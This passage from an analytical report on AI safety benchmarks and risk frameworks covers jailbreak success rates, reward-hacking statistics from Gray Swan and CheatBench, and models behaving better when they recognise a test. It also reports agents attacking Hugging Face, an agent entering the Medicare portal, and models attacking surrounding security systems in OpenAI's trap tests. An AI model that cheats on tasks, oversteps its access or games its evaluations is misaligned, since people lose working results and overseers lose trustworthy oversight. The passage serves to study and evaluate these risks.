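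The prompts may also fail to reflect the variety of what people really type. *AILUMINATE* lists this among many ways the benchmark could mislead its users, with possible remedies for each. MLCommons had adopted none of the three remedies for this problem, one of which was to collect prompts from chatbots in actual use. Ghosh and colleagues say privacy makes collecting such prompts almost impossible. The list later grew into a separate project, described in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). That project began with problems in MLCommons' trial version that could have given people a false sense of safety.

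### What happens when the user is an expert

AILuminate simulates users who send only one message, but a determined attacker rewrites a refused request until the model complies, a practice known as jailbreaking. The company PRISM Eval studied this for MLCommons with a program that improves its prompts automatically. In a preliminary analysis, the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Prompts that worked on one AI system often worked less well on another, so a fixed list may miss a particular model's weaknesses.

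By May 2026, AILuminate had become a family of benchmarks with 59,624 prompts and had covered 109 models. The safety tests were available in English, French and Chinese, and work on tests for agents was under way. MLCommons now has a separate jailbreak benchmark, which also uses combinations of text and images. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, systems that do well when people use them as intended can fail under attack. When a company advertises a safety grade from the original test, that grade reflects how its system handles ordinary and mildly devious users. An organisation that expects serious attackers should ask for the jailbreak result as well.

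### The cost of refusing too much

A chatbot that refused to answer anything would get an Excellent from AILuminate, because all the prompts are meant to provoke bad answers and a refusal never counts as one. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026 by a company that compares AI models, is meant to avoid this. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers.

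The requests come from five evaluations. Four are versions of the public evaluations FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse when faced with common jailbreaking techniques.

The data company Scale AI built one such test, FORTRESS, from more than 1,000 expert-written prompts, all requests for help with weapons, terrorism, political violence or financial crime. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a related subject. A group of language models judges the answers against criteria written for each prompt, according to Scale AI's *Fortress*. Scale AI gives every model one score for risky answers and another for needless refusals, and ranks models by the score for risky answers.

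Artificial Analysis combines the two qualities into one score, a weighted mean that gives refusals more weight because the harms it covers are so serious. The size of that extra weight can determine which model ranks first. The table uses invented models and weights, with an ordinary weighted average.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless ones | Equal weights | Refusals count double | Refusals count nine times as much |
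|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99% | 60% | 79.5 | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpful | 90% | 95% | 92.5 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 66.7 | 90.0 |

The cautious model outscores the helpful one once refusals count about four times as much as answers. With very uneven weights, even the useless model nearly catches up. A buyer running a children's website and one running a chemistry laboratory would reasonably choose different weights, so both would learn more from the two separate percentages than from the total.

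Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, including any filters the developers use there. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local computers without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. The test is meant to imitate a motivated attacker, who could download a model and leave the classifiers out. Artificial Analysis also has a separate chart for open-weight models.

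That makes sense for judging misuse, but the result doesn't describe an open model that a careful company runs behind a filter. AILuminate rated Mistral Large Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its answers, and the smaller Ministral 8B improved in the same way. So when a proprietary model beats an open one on the Artificial Analysis index, a filter may account for part of the difference.

A more basic objection is that refusing harmful requests is only part of being safe. Artificial Analysis introduces its index by mentioning recent incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't granting a criminal's request, so a test of refusals would probably not have predicted the attack. Artificial Analysis calls the index a first step. It deliberately started with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out bias,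 manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. It lists deception and malicious use of software tools for later versions. That order is reasonable, as long as readers don't assume that today's "safety" score already covers those later additions.

### Grading agents by what they do

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, also new in December, covers some of this missing behaviour. It belongs to Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Whitehead (2026) reported on 2 December, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that leading models differed widely in how they behaved as agents and that open-weight models did worst.

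Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and run them on new models. The results are grouped into nine risk areas. Four are catastrophic risks (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and the other five are more general ones such as security and bias. The tracker reports each benchmark separately, so readers don't have to rely on Gray Swan's opinion of how to weigh different risks, such as sycophancy and help with making nerve gas, against each other.

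The loss-of-control area includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a good result. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

An average over scenarios may not show whether an agent cheats often in a few scenarios or occasionally in all of them. An agent that always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others gets the same 8% score as one that cheats 8% of the time in every scenario. A company could use the first agent fairly safely if it avoided those two kinds of task, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

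Another benchmark, CheatBench from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives far higher figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench put the probability of cheating at 75% for Gemini, 78% for xAI's Grok and 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark came out about a month before Gray Swan tested the newest Gemini models, so Google may have reduced cheating since then. But much of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. Testers will see more cheating if they leave an answer key where the model can easily find it, and they don't know how often a customer's files will contain the equivalent.

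Instructions also affect how much agents cheat. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that telling an agent to do its own work is sometimes an effective way to reduce cheating. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they are poor forecasts of cheating in any particular office. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, adds that more factors cause results to vary as testers move from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

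For chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan tests safeguards instead. It reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt: 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in the chemical test. Both numbers look small, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

After 50 attempts, that comes to 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are only rough because real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from failures, and a developer may block the account. The figures still show why a rate per attempt should be reported with some idea of how many attempts people can make.

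Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, in which it has paid more than $1 million in prizes. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Contestants adapt their attacks to each model, which AILuminate's imaginary users can't do. But the attacks change from one competition to the next, so a falling success rate may reflect either better safeguards or less inventive contestants.

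### How a company gets a C+

In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute tries to judge things that none of these tests measures, such as whether a developer would delay a dangerous model, listen to an employee who raised the alarm or report a breach quickly. The institute graded nine companies in the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic came first with a C+, Meta was fourth, xAI seventh and Mistral last, AFP reports. Three Chinese developers came fifth, sixth and eighth.

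The index has six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathers evidence on more than 30 indicators from public sources and a questionnaire it sends to the companies. Seven researchers and governance experts then grade the companies on this evidence. No company received an A in any domain.

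In the 2025 editions, each panellist gave each company a letter grade per domain and could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute converted the letters into American grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain and then averaged the six domains. It asked panellists to grade against an absolute standard, not on a curve, so every company can do badly at once, which couldn't happen with AILuminate's reference system.

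Averaging letter grades has the problem described earlier for ordinal scales, and the result also depends on the weights. In this invented example, company P publishes a lot and company Q causes less harm.

| Domain | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C (2.0) | B (3.0) |
| Current harms | C (2.0) | A− (3.7) |
| Safety frameworks | B (3.0) | C (2.0) |
| Existential safety | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
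| Governance and accountability | B (3.0) | C (2.0) |
| Information sharing | A− (3.7) | D (1.0) |
| Average with equal weights | 2.45 | 2.12 |
| Average if current harms count triple | 2.34 | 2.51 |

P ranks above Q when all domains have equal weight, but below Q when current harms count three times as much as any other domain. Equal weighting is also a judgment, because it gives P's openness as much influence on the grade as the harm its products do. The institute's best answer is that it publishes the grades for each domain, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own. But most newspaper readers will remember only the overall grade of C+.

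Existential safety has an especially large effect on the overall grades. This domain covers preparation for threats to humanity, such as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence and escapes control. The 2026 edition describes all nine companies' efforts as "entirely inadequate". A domain that every company fails barely changes the ranking, but it lowers every overall grade. A company with a B in the other five domains and an F in this one averages 2.5, roughly a C+. Whether that grade seems too harsh or too generous will depend on how seriously the reader takes the danger.

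The panel also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". This is a judgement about how people should use AI. The concern is understandable from an institute that worries about powerful technology, but a panel of defence officials might have reached the opposite conclusion.

### Policies on paper

A company's documents show what it has promised, which may differ from what it does. OpenAI published a safety framework in 2023, but in 2026 it took 54 days to discover that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal, a delay that no one could have predicted from reading the framework.

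The index could also underrate a company. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's questionnaire, and all four finished fifth or lower. They may have weak safety practices, or decent ones that they didn't describe. The grades don't show which is true. The index's defenders can fairly reply that outsiders have no reason to trust precautions they can't see, and that a low grade gives secretive companies a reason to disclose more. But the grade then partly measures a company's willingness to answer a questionnaire.

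SaferAI rates only how well a company manages risk, compared with what is normal in older dangerous industries. Its 2025 ratings had four parts: finding risks, analysing them and deciding how much is tolerable, reducing them, and making sure somebody in the company is responsible. Raters scored specific criteria as percentages, largely from published documents, and combined the scores into a weighted average. In July 2025, Anthropic had the highest total, 35%, and xAI had the lowest of the five American companies, 18%. SaferAI considered even the best results weak.

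This method depends less on a panellist's overall impression. If a company loses points for not stating how much risk it will accept, it can find the criterion, read the explanation and dispute it. It can also gain the points by adding a paragraph about risk tolerance to its policy without changing its practices, whereas a carmaker has to change the car to do better in a crash test.

Rating documents is still useful, because a written limit gives employees, journalists and courts something to hold a company to. SaferAI's percentages are best read as a measure of how much a company has committed to. Finding out whether it keeps those commitments would require an auditor with access to its staff and records. SaferAI also examines developers' definitions of dangerous capability, which have their own problems.

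### Does a company index suit open models?

Mistral, the French company that came last in the 2026 index, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. It releases models that people can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that he was disappointed because Europe has been a leader in AI safety. He said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to the survey.

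In his reply, Tegmark explains why the panel had so little information about Mistral but doesn't address whether the questions were the right ones. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. Mistral can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer, so an index that gives marks for such measures will put Mistral at a disadvantage however conscientious the company is.

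But the disadvantage may reflect a real difference in risk. A user who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Leaving out the questions about monitoring would ignore how this lack of control affects safety. The same questions also miss benefits of openness, since independent researchers can examine an open model much more closely than a closed one.

It would be fairer to ask developers of open models about the precautions available to them, most of which come before release. For example, did the company check how easily someone could train the safeguards away, and what the model could do without them? Did it set a capability level above which it wouldn't release a model for download? Mistral would have little basis for objecting that these questions don't apply to it.

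## How are dangerous capability levels defined?

A developer that wants to hold back dangerous models, or protect them better, has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous. In their safety frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe one or more levels of a dangerous capability in words, test their models and tie safeguards to each level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because someone could steal the model or it could do damage from inside the company.

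The levels describe a model's capability, not its risk. A Critical model with strong safeguards could be less risky than a High model with weak ones, and OpenAI may release either. Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI instead scored risk before and after safeguards, and could release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower.

Because no level is defined as a test score, someone has to judge whether a set of results meets the definition. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders makes a recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying in its policy which tests it would base the decision on, because its best tests changed too often.

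### Three definitions for biological weapons

The table paraphrases the companies' levels for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Anthropic's comes from the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

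| Developer | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: replaces the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need for a new kind of weapon |
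| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

The lower levels are similar, but the higher ones differ, and Google DeepMind has no higher level. Anthropic counts a new weapon towards CB-2 only if its consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. If a model enabled an expert to develop a new toxin that could kill 2,000 people, OpenAI might well call the model Critical, while Anthropic would give it CB-1 at most.

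Definitions that involve "help" also need a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's example of a baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date makes it easier to notice small increases that add up across models. If each model gave attackers 10% more help than the one before, no single increase might look significant, but after ten increases the help would be about 2.6 times as great (1.1¹⁰).

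The disagreement is larger for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for untrustworthy AI systems in sensitive positions and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The same model could therefore be Critical at OpenAI, reach Google DeepMind's only level for cyberattacks and cross no threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic may still protect such a model carefully, since it says the policy doesn't cover every risk it considers important. But a customer who reads that the model has crossed no threshold could easily conclude, wrongly, that it isn't capable of dangerous cyberattacks.

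### How OpenAI declared Astra Critical

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that one OpenAI model scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and a later model scored 76% in November. OpenAI started planning as though every new model could reach the High capability level in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it treated a model as High in that area for the first time.

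OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification.

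A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected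 browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

This is strong evidence, but the definition requires "many" critical systems and OpenAI described only a few, so it had to judge that Astra's success would carry over to others. That seems reasonable, since the alternative was to let Astra attack dozens of critical systems first. But another company could have rated Astra only High based on the same results.

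OpenAI released Astra two days later and justified the release by the model's safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack, adding traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

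Outsiders can compare the evidence about Astra's capabilities with a written definition. But OpenAI didn't name a refusal rate that a Critical model has to reach, so they have no written standard for deciding whether 91.5% was good enough.

The definitions may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a finished version by early December.

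### Declaring a level as a precaution

OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm designation, but it started to tighten security at the beginning. This makes sense when a mistake would cost much more than the safeguards. Let p be the chance that a model has reached the level, L the expected loss if the company wrongly treats it as harmless, and C the cost of acting early. The precaution is worthwhile if

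p × L > C

If a loss would be $2 billion and the safeguards against it cost $50 million, the company should adopt them once the probability of the loss exceeds 2.5%. Few tests of a leading model could show that the probability is lower than that.

Anthropic has had the same difficulty with biology. In May 2025 it began applying its ASL-3 safeguards, stricter protections meant mainly to keep people with modest resources from making chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

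A company can also do what a level requires without declaring that a model has reached it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the level itself.

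Precautionary declarations make the levels less informative. If a company gives the same label to a model that has certainly reached High and one that only might have, nobody can use the labels to tell how fast capabilities are growing. Anthropic found that its uncertainty also weakened its case for action by governments and other companies. Companies could partly solve this problem by publishing two levels, one that the evidence supports and one that determines the safeguards.

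### Tiers based on harm

Even when a Critical rating is certain, it doesn't show how much harm to expect. Caputo and colleagues, who reported on a 2025 meeting of experts convened by an Oxford research group, recommend basing tiers on expected harm where it can be estimated. For example, an acceptable tier might allow an 85% chance of fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm, but not 95% and 5%. This is closer to Kaplan and Garrick's curve than to a single expected value, because it limits the chances of minor and serious harm separately.

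With harm-based tiers, a company could work within a "risk budget". For example, if better refusals cost $500,000 and reduce misuse by 10%, the company could compare them with its other options and choose the cheapest combination that brings the risk down to an acceptable tier. Regulators could instead require particular safeguards whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this might be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk.

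One proposal is to start with cyberattacks, because many attacks get reported and minor harm will probably come before major harm. Loss of control is much harder to estimate. When a harm can't be quantified, tiers would be defined by scenarios, and by capability levels only if scenarios don't work either. Each tier would also have a safety buffer to allow for measurement error, with larger buffers for more dangerous tiers. If the limit is a 1% chance of serious harm and the buffer is a factor of ten, a system with an estimated chance of 0.2% would exceed the buffered limit of 0.1%.

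The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. They must define the tiers by capabilities but may add propensities and estimates of risk, so the code allows harm-based tiers without requiring them.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold for harm and leaves large developers to work out which capabilities could cause it. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk.

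New York's legislature originally set the harm threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law and appear to have replaced the 100 with "more than 50". Neither law gives a minimum probability for the harm. California's covers a "foreseeable and material risk", which could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

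OpenAI bases its capability levels on a far higher threshold of harm than California's law does: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion in property would be well above California's threshold but well below OpenAI's. The companies handle this mismatch with separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy California's law and the European code, and Anthropic also addresses California's definition outside its main policy.

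### How other regulators set acceptable risk

Under safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Americans had roughly a 5-in-10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the limit for the plant was about 5 in 10 million. A similar goal applies to cancer deaths.

Aviation regulators started from the accident record. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had around 100 possible failures that could each be catastrophic, and divided the risk among them:

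10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

Each such failure should therefore happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

Food regulators often set limits without estimating probabilities. They find the highest daily dose of an additive that does not harm animals and usually divide it by 100, which allows a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. But for traces of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a lifetime cancer risk of up to one in a million.

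Medicines have no general limit on acceptable risk, because it depends on the disease and on the other treatments available. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, but in 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent patients from taking it during pregnancy.

The nuclear and aviation limits both started from risks that people already faced. AI has no such record for the worst harms, but regulators could still borrow aviation's method of dividing up a total acceptable risk. Suppose a country accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of an AI disaster each year. If that risk is divided equally among five developers and four kinds of disaster, each developer could impose an annual risk of 1 in 200,000 for each kind. At present, each company decides for itself when it has reduced its risk enough, and nobody adds up the risks that remain. The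 next section discusses whether anyone can estimate such small probabilities for AI.

Anthropic's approach is more like the one for medicines, since it must explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, although drug companies don't approve their own drugs. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, partly because competition tempts companies to cut corners. They would also leave benefits out of the tiers until measurements improve, because they think benefits are even harder to measure than risks. For example, it is hard to predict how much a particular model will contribute to curing cancer.

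### Did Anthropic weaken its commitments?

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't have adequate protections ready before its models reached the next capability level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still let the company deploy a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards.

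The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. But it now treats the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone.

Anthropic still commits to delays in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else in building such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures are at least as good. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to delay in the case that worries critics most, a close race against careless competitors. Anthropic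 says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic gives three main reasons for changing the policy: the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected, governments acted slowly, and the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

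These are good reasons for changing the policy, but they don't refute the criticism. A promise to pause is most valuable when competitors keep going, and Anthropic has withdrawn it in that situation. The company could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors. In its favour, it announced the change openly and before it reached the higher levels. Leaving in place a promise it no longer expected to keep would also have misled people more.

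Anthropic also now requires itself to publish a risk report every three to six months and to acknowledge significant risks even if other companies' models add more risk. If it relies on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or if the trust asks for it.

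OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Still, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and held back certain larger runs for longer. A company can evidently manage a pause of a few weeks on its own, but no leading developer has tried one lasting a year.

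Anthropic has also revised its thresholds and tests several times, often in ways that made them easier to satisfy. In October 2024, it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it decided they didn't have to protect against sophisticated insiders. It changed the definition of CB-2 in May 2026, shortly before it launched Mythos 5.

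The July 2026 revision concerns automated research. Anthropic has clarified that its threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. If AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, and AI systems doing research doubled it back to normal, that wouldn't cross the threshold. The definition is coherent, but it means AI could do a large part of the research before the company declares that the threshold has been crossed.

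Other revisions made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. It has a plausible explanation for most of its changes, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrected a mistake or let Anthropic avoid an inconvenient level. They could tell more easily if Anthropic rated each new model under both the old and the new wording for a year after every revision. If the new wording gave a lower level, readers could judge whether Anthropic's reason for the change was good enough.

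## Can AI risk be given as a probability of loss?

Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it down into smaller failures that have happened. American nuclear engineers did this on a large scale in the 1970s, and several research groups are now trying to do it for AI. They want to be able to say, for example, that there is a 10% chance that AI will add more than $1 billion to this year's cybercrime losses. A capability level such as High or Critical can't support a claim like that on its own.

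### The nuclear precedent

By the early 1970s, no accident at an American nuclear power station had killed a member of the public, so nobody could estimate the risk by counting deaths. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led a government study, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, that estimated it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the study the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

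An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works. In this invented example, a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pump fails in 1% of leaks, and the reactor building then fails to hold in the radioactive material 10% of the time. The yearly chance of a release is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. The pump fails if a valve jams (0.9%) or if it has no power. It has no power only if the grid fails (5%) and the backup generator also fails (2%), which gives 0.1%. The chance that at least one of two independent causes occurs is

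P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

which is almost exactly 1% here. But if half of the grid failures come from earthquakes that also wreck the generator, the causes are not independent. The chance of having no power rises from 0.1% to just over 2.5%, and the chance of a release more than triples.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's executive summary gave 100 reactors together about the same chance as meteorites of killing 1,000 or more people in a year, roughly one in a million. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the use of event trees and fault trees but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the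 executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident made more credible the earlier finding by Rasmussen's team that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

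The accident did less to support the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. American commercial reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance that a core would have melted. One accident can't show whether the estimate was too low or the country was unlucky. The study had shown engineers where to look for risks before anyone could trust its overall probability, and the Commission used the method more and more over the following years.

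### From a benchmark score to dollars

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. SaferAI, a non-profit that also rates developers, published one of the most detailed attempts at such modeling in three papers in December 2025. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score should be an input to a risk model, not its output. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

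The analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. There are about 560 possible combinations, so they keep nine that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. These range from phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. In one, criminal gangs attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

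They then break the scenario into parts:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success breaks down further into the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network, running malicious code, moving to other computers and copying data. An attack succeeds only if every step does. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

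Next, the analysts estimate each part without AI, using police reports, surveys by security companies and past cases. For ransomware against small companies, they assume ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. These inputs are shaky, since the average ransom the analysts derived from one security company's surveys was about four times another company's figure. As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that each gang would collect $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member if it has ten members, which seems plausible for professional criminals before expenses. A check like this would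 catch a tenfold error, but probably not a twofold one.

Specialists also review the estimates. Murray and colleagues tested whether one reviewer would notice mistakes by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

The hardest part is estimating how the figures change when attackers have AI. Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and pick five from each benchmark. For each task, they ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task, meaning more than nine times out of ten, but nothing harder. The experts then estimate how likely a gang with full access to that model would be to complete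 a particular step of the attack. Repeating the question for progressively harder tasks links benchmark results to each input of the risk model.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. With ten inputs and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

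A Bayesian network joins the estimates. It is a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Each input depends on a benchmark score B, and each step of the attack also depends on the step before it. For n steps, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

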